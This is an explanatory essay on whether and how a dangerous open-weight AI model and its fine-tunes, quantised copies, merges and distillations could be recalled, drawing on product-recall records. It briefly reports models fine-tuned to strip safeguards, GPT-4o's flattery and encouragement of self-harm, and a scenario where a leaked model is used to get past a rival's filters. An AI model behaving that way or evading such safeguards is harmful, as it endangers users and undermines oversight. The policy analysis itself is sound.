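# Recalling a dangerous AI model and the models derived from it

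## What recalling a model would involve

Recalling an AI model means getting back or disabling copies that its developer has already supplied. The term comes from consumer products, as when a carmaker asks owners to bring in cars with faulty brakes. A developer or government might want to recall a model that turns out after release to give real help with building a weapon or attacking computer networks. If the model is popular, people will usually have adapted it, shrunk it, combined it with others and trained new models on its outputs by then, and the results circulate under other names. How many of these copies and derived models a recall could reach depends on what a model consists of and who holds it.

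### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine the model's output for a given input. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives as the minimum memory needed to load the model in its original form. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run, change and copy the model, and every copy is as good as the original.

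A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users send requests to it over the internet and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take and use freely. For a recall, the important difference is between letting customers customise a model on the company's own servers and letting them download it.

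Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not roll back in the same way. At the time of the comparison, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Providers of hosted models also decide when to retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of applications that lost the model they ran on, lists notice periods of six months for OpenAI's generally available models, 60 days for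 Anthropic's, and as little as two weeks for previews.

If someone leaks the weights of a hosted model, the developer loses this control much as if it had published them. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer cannot shut down the systems that other people build on leaked or published weights.

### What people make from a model

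A derivative is any model that someone makes from another model, its parent. Some sources use a narrower definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. The study's definition leaves out distillation, which doesn't require the parent's weights. But a recall can't ignore distillation, because it can carry a dangerous ability into a new model.

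A *fine-tune* is a model that someone has trained further from its parent's weights, for example to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. Its weights differ only slightly from the parent's, and it keeps most of the parent's abilities. The parent's safeguards carry over less reliably. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken them. The maker of a fine-tune needs the parent's weights, unless they use a company's fine-tuning service. In that case the fine-tune stays on the company's servers, where the company can switch it off.

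An *adapter* does a similar job without altering the parent. Its maker freezes the parent's weights and trains a small additional set that works alongside them. Both the maker and anyone who later uses the adapter need the parent's weights. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course guide, tells students who publish an adapter to name the exact base model and revision, since the adapter's file holds only the additional weights and some settings. The maker can also merge the adapter into the parent and publish the result as a single file, which runs on its own like any fine-tune.

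A *quantised copy* holds the same weights as the original model at lower numerical precision, so that it fits on smaller machines. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 cuts the memory needed for Llama 3.1 405B from 810 gigabytes to 405, and the number of high-end Nvidia chips from eleven to eight, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Making a quantised copy requires the original model's weights. The copy may perform slightly worse, but for the purposes of a recall it is more or less the original model.

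A *merge* is a model made by combining the weights of two or more other models, and it inherits something from each of them. This complicates a recall, because only one of those models might be dangerous, and nobody can tell without testing whether the merge kept the dangerous ability.

In *distillation*, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student inherits behaviour but none of the teacher's weights. Its developer needs only the outputs, so even a hosted model can have descendants that the original developer doesn't control. Students can also be far smaller than their teachers. *Beyond Release* estimates that the hardware for running DeepSeek v3, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, costs at least $256,000. One of the distilled versions of R1 runs on a personal computer.

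Finally, a *fork* is a copy that someone re-uploads or develops further under their own control. Making one takes the weights and an account on a hosting site. An unaltered fork is called a *mirror*, and it has all of the original model's properties.

An adapter is the only one of these derivatives that stops working if its parent model disappears, because the others have all the weights they need in their own files.

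### Withdrawal and recall

Product-safety law distinguishes withdrawing a product from recalling it, and the *EU AI Act* (2024) applies this distinction to AI systems. Article 3(17) defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Article 3(16) defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system already supplied to deployers returned to the provider, taken out of service, or disabled.

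Withdrawal solves much of the problem with a faulty kettle, because once shipments stop, the number of faulty kettles can only fall as owners throw them away. But the number of copies of a model can keep rising after the developer stops offering it, because weights don't wear out and each person who holds them can supply others. Returning the model achieves nothing either, since a holder who sends the file back still has it. The remaining options are removal from service and disabling, which both depend on the holder doing something because an ordinary weights file has no remote off switch.

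Both of the Act's definitions concern AI *systems*, while the Act defines a general-purpose AI *model* separately, as something that developers can build into many systems. Read literally, "recall" covers a chatbot that runs on a set of weights but not the weights themselves. The definition of recall also refers to systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist with a copy at home seems to fall outside it. Because the Act defines a recall by its aim, a measure with that aim counts as a recall even if it disables only one copy in a hundred. A separate measure of a recall's success is its completion rate, the share of affected items that it corrects, gets back or disables.

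### One family tree: IBM's Granite 3.1

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records on Hugging Face to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models there. One tree, for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contains the base model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children (five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies). Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants, so the other 128 derivatives, nearly nine in ten of the total, all descend from those two.

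If IBM decided that Granite 3.1 was dangerous and deleted the base model's page, all 146 derivatives would still work, judging by the records. The 13 quantised copies have their own pages, so anyone could still download the base model at slightly lower precision. The five direct fine-tunes would keep working because each has a full set of weights. Two of them have descendants, which make up the other 128 derivatives. Some of those 128 may be adapters, which need a parent model, but none attaches directly to IBM's base model (all 18 of its direct children are fine-tunes or quantised copies), so the parents they need would still be available.

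Deleting the model from IBM's page would prevent anyone from starting a new fine-tune there, and software that fetches the model by name would fail the next time it tried, unless it had kept a local copy. But deletion could also make the derivatives harder to find. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the platform's guide to its documentation format, people who upload a derivative can name its parent in a field called "base_model", and visitors can look up all the models that name a given parent. IBM would do well to save that list before deleting anything.

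Deleting the two fine-tunes that have descendants wouldn't help much more. It would remove the busiest source of new derivatives, but the 128 existing derivatives have their own files. The tree also shows only the minimum number of derivatives, because Laufer and colleagues count only links recorded on Hugging Face. It omits undeclared fine-tunes, mirrors on other sites and copies on private disks. Granite isn't an extreme case, since some models in the same data are nearly 40 generations removed from their original model.

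### Finding, reaching and stopping

To recall a model, IBM would need to do three things besides deleting a page: find the copies and derivatives, reach the people who hold them, and get those people to stop using them. The developer of a hosted model already has the copies and can stop running them itself, which completes all three steps unless someone has distilled the model.

The three steps multiply. Suppose a developer finds 80% of the copies, reaches the holders of 60% of those, and persuades half of the holders it reaches, with one copy each. The completion rate is then

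$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.24,$$

or 24%. These numbers are invented, and for open weights nobody would know the first one, because nobody knows how many copies exist. The calculation also treats all copies as equal, when the copy that matters most may belong to the person least willing to give it up.

Some evidence on all three steps comes from models with a different kind of defect. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because opening the file can run hidden code. They searched for these models in public GitHub code, software packages, declared fine-tunes and applications hosted on Hugging Face. One small model that classifies sentiment in text appeared in 449 code repositories, 24 fine-tunes and 82 applications. Five of the repositories also distributed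 ready-to-run software that included the model. Finding a model therefore requires searching well beyond the platform that published it, and this search could only cover public code and declared links.

Reaching the holders is even harder. A carmaker can often find owners through registration records, but a developer that publishes weights may have little more than a download count. Tse and colleagues point out that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to see who uses the model or passes it on. A notice on the model's page reaches only those who come back to read it. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that security warnings stayed attached to the flagged model while people went on reusing it elsewhere.

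A holder who gets the message still has to act on it. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas a fix for an open-weight model works only where users choose to install it, as Bengio and colleagues note. In the security study, 22% of the flagged models appeared in at least one public code repository, and only four of the 24 fine-tunes of the sentiment model had moved to a safer file format. These figures suggest that a public warning alone takes few copies out of use. They don't establish that users defied warnings, because the study doesn't show how many had seen one, and the flagged model with the most references in code was one that Hugging Face maintains for software tests. A recall would require more than a change of file format. A company that has built a product on a fine-tune would have to give the product up or rebuild it, and someone who wants the model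 to do harm has no reason to comply.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some argue that release cannot be undone, because a determined holder can always keep a copy, so the decision that matters is the one made before release. Others think a partial recall is worth having, because taking a model off the main platforms and getting ordinary users to drop it prevents a good deal of casual misuse, even if some copies survive. Others consider recall the wrong tool and would put the effort into defences against the harm itself, because comparable models will often still be available after one is withdrawn.

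## The view that release cannot be undone

Many people who work on open-weight models treat publishing the weights as final. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, concluded that developers of models with widely available weights "cannot rescind access to the weights". Its example was Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the transfer. The agency inferred that restrictions would work best on unreleased models.

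Later statements are just as firm. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank report, that open weights "come with no undo button". Companies that publish weights agree. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight model Inkling, states that "release is irreversible". Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, add that a company can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. The companies' agreement is more credible because both have a commercial interest in making open release look manageable.

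### The argument

The case rests on three premises:

1. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can supply others.
2. The developer can't see who holds copies or what they do with them.
3. Holders decide whether to install a fix, and they can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model.

The conclusion is that the decision to release is the last point at which a developer can reliably control the model.

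The first premise has more serious consequences than it seems, because anyone with a copy of the model can share modified versions as well as the original file. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which people with no technical skill can download and run it. Casper and colleagues have already counted thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

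The conclusion matters most when a developer is unsure how dangerous its model is, because a developer that waits can still publish later. Suppose that publishing brings a benefit $B$, but that with probability $p$ the model turns out to be dangerous and does harm $L$. Publishing now is worth $B - pL$ on average. A developer that waits until it knows the answer publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth $(1-p)B - d$, where $d$ is the cost of the delay. Waiting is better when

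$$p(L - B) > d.$$

If the chance of danger is 2%, the harm would be 100 times the benefit, and waiting would lose half the benefit, then the left side is $1.98B$ and the right side is $0.5B$, so the developer should wait. A recall that undid a share $r$ of both the harm and the benefit would multiply the left side by $1-r$. If harm is proportional to the number of copies, the 24% completion rate from the earlier example still leaves the left side at about $1.5B$. Publishing immediately would be the better choice only if the recall undid more than about three quarters of the harm.

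These numbers are invented, and publishing could be the better choice with different ones. The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is, since it assumes that the developer eventually finds out whether the model is dangerous.

### Testing for the worst case

People who take this view want developers to test what a model can do without its safeguards, because anyone who holds the model can train them away. Thinking Machines did this before it published Inkling and a smaller version. It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models did about as well as open-weight models that were already available, and the company released Inkling and the smaller version.

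OpenAI ran a similar study before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that OpenAI concluded from the study that release could add new biological capabilities. But Bengio and colleagues report that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability, and OpenAI published the weights.

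Thinking Machines' test measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If release is irreversible, each published model becomes a permanent part of the baseline for judging the next one. A series of releases could then each pass the test while the total risk kept growing, a possibility Bengio and colleagues warn about.

Tse and colleagues would treat some levels of capability as dangerous in an open-weight model even if they might be tolerable in a hosted one. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer should suspend the release of a red model. The framework has no recall step for a model that enters the red zone after its release. They call instead for "ecosystem-level responses", because the developer can no longer act alone.

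Testing also has a limit, whatever threshold is chosen. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a hosted model, so Anthropic can still restrict it if the worry proves justified, but a developer that publishes weights under the same uncertainty loses that option. But if tests can never show safety, a rule of publishing only models shown to be safe would forbid every capable open-weight release. Few holders of this view want that, so in practice they have to decide how much unresolved risk to accept.

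One way to reduce that risk is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a holder can't reactivate knowledge that the model never had. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, in which this filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues note that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a suitable textbook or scientific paper.

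### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches what happens before going further. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that begins with a limited group sending requests to a hosted model, continues with monitored public access, and may end with open weights. It places hosted fine-tuning between hosted access and open weights, and believes this stage gives users most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than plain hosted access, but the company can still monitor users and cut them off. The company lists what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next as an open question.

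A prominent example from August 2026 is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had trained to find security flaws in software. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. It then published all 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with them. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the risk framework with Z.AI, told eWeek that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in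 Coding, Cybersecurity*).

A two-week delay can give software maintainers a head start on fixing vulnerable code, and Z.AI had already listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is a short time to learn how people will misuse a model. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

Even the hosted stages are not completely revocable, because an account holder may have distilled the model before the developer closes the account.

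### Forms of access that stay revocable

Casper and colleagues examine three techniques that would let people run part or all of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control. They treat all three as possible steps toward open weights, because none lets users run the whole model independently.

*Split deployment* divides the model between the user and the developer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. The user's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the others, so neither can produce an answer alone. The developer withdraws the model by switching off its own part.

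The main drawback is delay. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the two machines have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange takes a twentieth of a second, communication alone adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. There is also a security problem, because a user may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when both the model and its hidden part are small. Researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes for large models, or how many layers a developer would need to keep.

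*Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they have permission to run it, so a copy of the file is useless on any other machine. If the chips have to renew their permission regularly, the developer can recall the model by refusing the renewal. If they need permission only once, the developer can limit where the model spreads but can't take it back. Either way, users need specialised hardware, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford, and someone has to build and maintain a system for certifying models and machines, which change all the time.

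*Encrypted inference* uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form, and only the developer can encrypt matching inputs. Users run the model themselves but have to send each input to the developer first, so the model becomes useless to them once the developer stops answering. The method requires so much computation that existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times too large.

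Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encrypted inference to help in niche applications at best. All three techniques also remove some of what makes open weights attractive. A hospital that wants to run a model without an internet connection, for instance, can't use one that must contact its developer for every token or every input.

### What developers disclose

Staged release was hard to find in the documentation of the leading open-weight models of 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of 16 prominent models. Ten were language or multimodal models released that year, each the most downloaded from a different organisation on Hugging Face as of October 2025. The other six generate images or video, and earlier research had linked them to deepfakes. The researchers recorded how much information each model's documentation contained about five kinds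 of safeguard.

None of the 16 models came with any mention of staged deployment or of provenance, which covers the tools for recognising a model and tracing what people have made from it. Only gpt-oss came with an account of tests on deliberately altered versions. Filtering training data for safety was discussed most often, with at least a sentence for eight of the models.

In the survey, "no mention" doesn't mean "not implemented". A company may have given a few partners early access without writing about it. Missing documentation on provenance matters more for a recall, because other people can use a tracing tool only if they know it exists. The survey also predates the releases of 2026. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5, which the survey covers, mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company later publicly announced the staged release of GLM-5.3. This doesn't show that other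 companies have changed their practice.

### How far the argument goes

A developer can decide whether to release its own model, but not whether someone else releases one with the same capability. Özcan and colleagues observe that, because the industry has no common standard, one company can release with minimal evaluation a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Withholding a model may also gain little time. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Withholding a single model is therefore no permanent protection, though a few months can be valuable to people fixing software.

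It also doesn't follow from the premises that nothing after release is worth doing. A developer can't be sure of getting every copy back, but the number of copies may still matter, and some of the same sources think it does. Bengio and colleagues write that when hosting platforms remove a model, they create "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", although motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. These are expert judgements, and the sources don't measure how much harm such steps prevent.

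Surviving copies make a recall pointless only if a single copy can do almost as much harm as thousands. This is plausible for a model that could help a small, skilled group start a pandemic, since the group needs only one copy. It is much less plausible for a model that makes fake sexual images of real people, because that harm grows with the number of users, and many of them would give up if they couldn't find an easy download.

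## The view that a partial recall is worth having, and the record of product recalls

Supporters of a partial recall accept that some copies of a dangerous model will survive. Car recalls miss some faulty cars too, but they are still considered worthwhile because each repaired car is one fewer that can kill its driver. If each copy of a model does an expected harm $h$, a recall that disables $n$ copies prevents an expected harm of $nh$, however many copies it misses. The recall is worth doing if $nh$ outweighs its downsides, including what honest users lose. Bengio and colleagues make a version of this argument when they judge that platform takedowns deter casual misusers.

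The calculation assumes that disabling one copy doesn't affect the others, which is true of cars but less clearly true of files. Past recalls still provide real figures for how much a recall can achieve, and a few involved things that spread by themselves or that anyone could copy.

### Plans for correcting a model after release

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to recall dangerous AI models from the market. That autumn, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out what a developer would need to do. It describes five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, capping how much people can use the model, limiting its features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. A shutdown can range from taking the model off the market to destroying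 it.

Most of the work comes before an incident. The developer decides what evidence will trigger a correction and who is authorized to order it, and it arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. It then monitors how people use the model, applies the correction if needed, and tests the repaired model before restoring service.

One of their invented scenarios shows how this could happen. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use that model to find ways around the filters on a rival company's hosted model. The hosted model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The rival considers keeping its approved customers connected, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it cuts everyone off. It moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators, trains its filters against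 the leaked model, and restores service. Nobody in the scenario tries to recall the leaked model, which is still in circulation at the end.

This omission is deliberate. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose developers control access, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. They expect even hosted models to become harder to shut down as more customers build on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

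A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), makes these corrections one layer of a "defence in depth", in which several safeguards overlap so that none has to be perfect. That fits the case for a partial recall, but the corrections still rely on continuous logging and monitoring, which a developer can't do for weights on other people's machines. Neither proposal estimates what share of an open-weight model's copies a recall could reach, so the best available evidence comes from other industries.

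### Cars, whose owners are on a register

US vehicle recalls are close to the best case. Manufacturers must write to the registered owners and offer a free remedy, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tracks how many vehicles they fix. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate for recalls begun in each year from 2014 to 2024 ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%.

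The rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment are much lower. Of the twelve yearly averages for these products from 2021 to 2024, ten were below 30%, and the lowest was 5.3%. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to registration, since states record who owns each vehicle but not who owns each child seat. People who download open weights are more like the owners of child seats, because states don't keep records of who they are either.

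The way the agency calculates completion rates would matter a great deal for a model. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles remedied}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable}}.$$

Subtracting scrapped and exported cars from a recall's total makes sense, because a scrapped car can't hurt anyone and an exported one is no longer on American roads. But a copy of a model on a foreign server is still as useful to an attacker. Suppose 1,000 copies exist, and the developer gets 240 disabled and excludes 600 as abroad or untraceable. The car formula gives 240 out of 400, or 60%, although 760 copies still work. A model recall should therefore include the copies it fails to reach in the total, if anyone can estimate their number.

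Repair rates also fall sharply as vehicles age. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, owners had 84% of vehicles repaired when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, but only 34% when it was ten or more. Newer cars go back to dealers for servicing, and the dealer usually knows the owner, whereas older cars have changed hands. The equivalent for a model would be to recall it within weeks of release, before people have passed copies on and built on them.

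Having the repair ready also helps. When manufacturers could offer one within 60 days of reporting the defect, they fixed about 67% of vehicles, compared with about 45% when it took more than a year. The agency can't fully separate the effect of the delay from other differences between these recalls, but a plausible explanation is that owners get frustrated and give up when they hear there are no parts. This supports the UK AI Security Institute's suggestion that developers offer a safer replacement.

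Even with a register, many recall letters don't reach owners. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) describes one manufacturer's finding that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been receiving its notices. Leaving owners to check for themselves works worse. In a 2019 survey, only 18% of respondents had ever used the agency's website to check for recalls. A developer that puts a warning on a model's download page is relying on users to check in roughly the same way. NHTSA can order manufacturers to send more notices, but it can't make owners get their cars fixed.

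Some carmakers can now avoid the visit to the dealer by sending a software fix over the air. In 2024, recalls remedied at least partly this way covered about 6.8 million vehicles, roughly three quarters of them Teslas. The annual report doesn't include a separate completion rate for these recalls. The manufacturer can reach these cars directly because they connect to its servers, and in that respect they resemble a hosted model. An open-weight file doesn't connect to anything unless its holder chooses to run software that does.

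### The Takata airbags

The largest vehicle recall in US history covered more than 67 million airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, whose inflators could explode and throw metal at the people in the car. Carmakers replaced the airbags for free. A 2015 settlement with the government provided for an independent monitor to oversee the work, and led to a much larger effort than usual.

By January 2021, about 50 million of the inflators had been repaired or otherwise accounted for (for example, because the car had been scrapped), according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). In 2026, twelve years after the main recall began, more than 4.8 million of the roughly 40 million affected vehicles, or about one in eight, still had the old airbags, according to figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX in Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*.

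The number had fallen by 20% in two years. CARFAX estimates that owners scrap 4.5% of all US cars each year, or about 9% over two years. So ordinary scrapping could account for nearly half of the fall, and perhaps more, because these cars are older than average. Consumer Reports also attributes part of the progress to cars going out of service. Model recalls would not benefit in this way, because weights don't wear out.

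Persistence did help, with additional repairs rising by an average of 219% when state motor vehicle departments sent recall letters under their own logos. For an AI model, the most useful comparison may be a hosting platform, which could write to people the developer has never met if they had to log in to download the model. Someone would have to keep a list of those downloaders, and it wouldn't include anyone who got the model from a friend or another site.

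The remaining airbags continued to kill people. NHTSA had confirmed 18 US deaths by January 2021, and its *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles* gives a total of 28 by February 2026. NHTSA reported that one person died in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning. Both sides of the argument about partial recalls can cite this record, because the recall left enough defective airbags in vehicles to kill people for years but removed tens of millions of others.

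### Household goods

A company that sells toasters usually doesn't know who owns them. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 recalls that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had closed. That is about as high as the rate for cars, but it includes stock that manufacturers, distributors and shops still held. For products already in consumers' hands, the rate was below 10%, according to *Two days at CPSC talking about recall effectiveness and agency priorities* (2017), an account of the same workshop by the child-safety group Kids In Danger. The group adds that recalls with poor returns tend to stay open longer, so they are missing from the data and the true average is probably lower.

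A short calculation shows how different the two rates are. Suppose companies corrected everything they still held, a share $s$ of all recalled items, and consumers had 10% of the rest corrected. An overall rate of 65% then requires

$$s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.65,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.61$. Under these assumptions, about 61% of the recalled items had never reached a consumer. In the terms used earlier, most of the success came from withdrawal. Open weights have no warehouse stock to recover, so the rate for goods in people's homes is the better guide.

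The 10% figure may be too pessimistic. The correction rate counts only people who use the company's remedy. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, points out that someone who hears about a faulty fast-food toy may simply throw it away, which removes the hazard without raising the rate. People who delete a model are just as unlikely to report it. In 32 recalls described in CPSC's *Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(e)*, about a quarter of the consumers thought to be using the product contacted the company, though they may not have stopped using it.

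Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) uses an estimate of only 6 to 10%, even though it counts discarded products as well. Some owners never hear about the recall, some don't care, and others expect the refund to be more trouble than it is worth. Even when the company pays for the refund or repair, the owner has to spend time getting it. Williams reports that contacting buyers directly works best, which is only possible if the seller knows who they are.

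### Maize, software and gun files

Some recalls have involved products that multiply. Aventis engineered StarLink maize to produce a protein that kills insects, and in 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it only for animal feed and industrial use, because the protein might cause allergies in people. In September 2000, environmental groups announced that they had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies then recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of US maize land. Pollen had drifted into neighbouring fields, grain handlers had mixed harvests, and the protein turned up in the seed of other varieties.

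Aventis could find the farmers who had bought its seed, but nobody could trace the grain after it was mixed. The company paid to divert much of the harvest to approved uses, and the US government bought contaminated seed from small seed companies. The whole effort has no single completion rate. Mills and seed companies tested for the protein and found less of it over time, and in 2008 US regulators dropped their recommendation to keep testing.

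So a recall can work against something that reproduces, but StarLink was easier to recall than a model for two reasons. American farmers mostly buy new hybrid maize seed each year, which gave seed companies a regular chance to remove contaminated lots, whereas holders of a model never need to buy it again. A cheap test could also detect the StarLink protein in any variety it had got into, and testing for a model's descendants is much harder.

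Log4j is closer to an AI model in how people use it. It is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its volunteer maintainers published a fix for a flaw that let attackers take over the machines running it, but they had no list of users. Many companies didn't know they had Log4j, because it came inside other software they had bought, so each had to search its own systems and pay for the work itself. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

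Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, nearly three years after a free fix came out. This figure covers new downloads and doesn't measure how many vulnerable copies remain installed. The old versions were still available, and software set to use a particular version keeps downloading it until someone changes the setting. Taking a dangerous model off the main platforms would at least stop that kind of accidental spread.

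Fixing a model is also harder than fixing Log4j. With open-source software, outsiders can read the code, find the cause of a flaw and propose a fix. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that this works less well when a developer publishes only the weights and keeps the training data. Outsiders can adjust the model's behaviour, but they may have to wait for the original developer to fix a deeper flaw, much as customers of a closed model do.

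The nearest precedent to a recall of open weights involves design files for a gun. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department told the group to take the files down while officials considered whether publishing them broke arms-export rules, and the group complied. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, according to *Forbes*, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites. The order bound only the group, which was the one holder the government knew of, and not the people who already had the files. It was therefore a withdrawal rather than a recall, and there is no sign that it recovered any copies.

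Large models should be somewhat easier to trace than gun designs. The Liberator files were small enough to email, while the largest models need expensive chips, which many users will rent from a cloud company that knows who its customers are. A model that runs on a laptop can't be traced this way.

### When survivors can multiply

An airbag that escapes the recall endangers the people in one car. A surviving model file endangers whoever its holder chooses to share it with, so a high completion rate may not last. Suppose a recall disables a share $c$ of all copies and the number of surviving copies then doubles every $T$ months. The total is back to where it started after

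$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right).$$

If a recall disables 95% of the copies and the rest double in number every month, there are as many copies as before after 4.3 months. If it disables 73.4%, the best yearly average for US vehicle recalls, this takes about 1.9 months. If it disables 24%, as in the earlier example, it takes less than two weeks.

These results depend heavily on how fast people keep copying the model, which a recall can also change. If removing the model from major platforms lengthens the doubling time from one month to six, the number of copies takes 26 months to recover from the 95% recall. In practice it wouldn't keep doubling for that long, because many users will have moved to newer models and may have no reason to copy the old one. So making copies harder to find could matter as much as getting people to delete the ones they have, and it requires the cooperation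 of a few platforms instead of thousands of holders.

Slower copying does little about derivatives, though. Someone who keeps a copy can fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name, and people who download it may not know that they have a recalled model. Seed companies could test any variety of maize for StarLink's protein, but a platform that searches for a recalled model by name, or by an exact match with the original file, will miss a fine-tuned version.

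### Whether the holder wants the defect fixed

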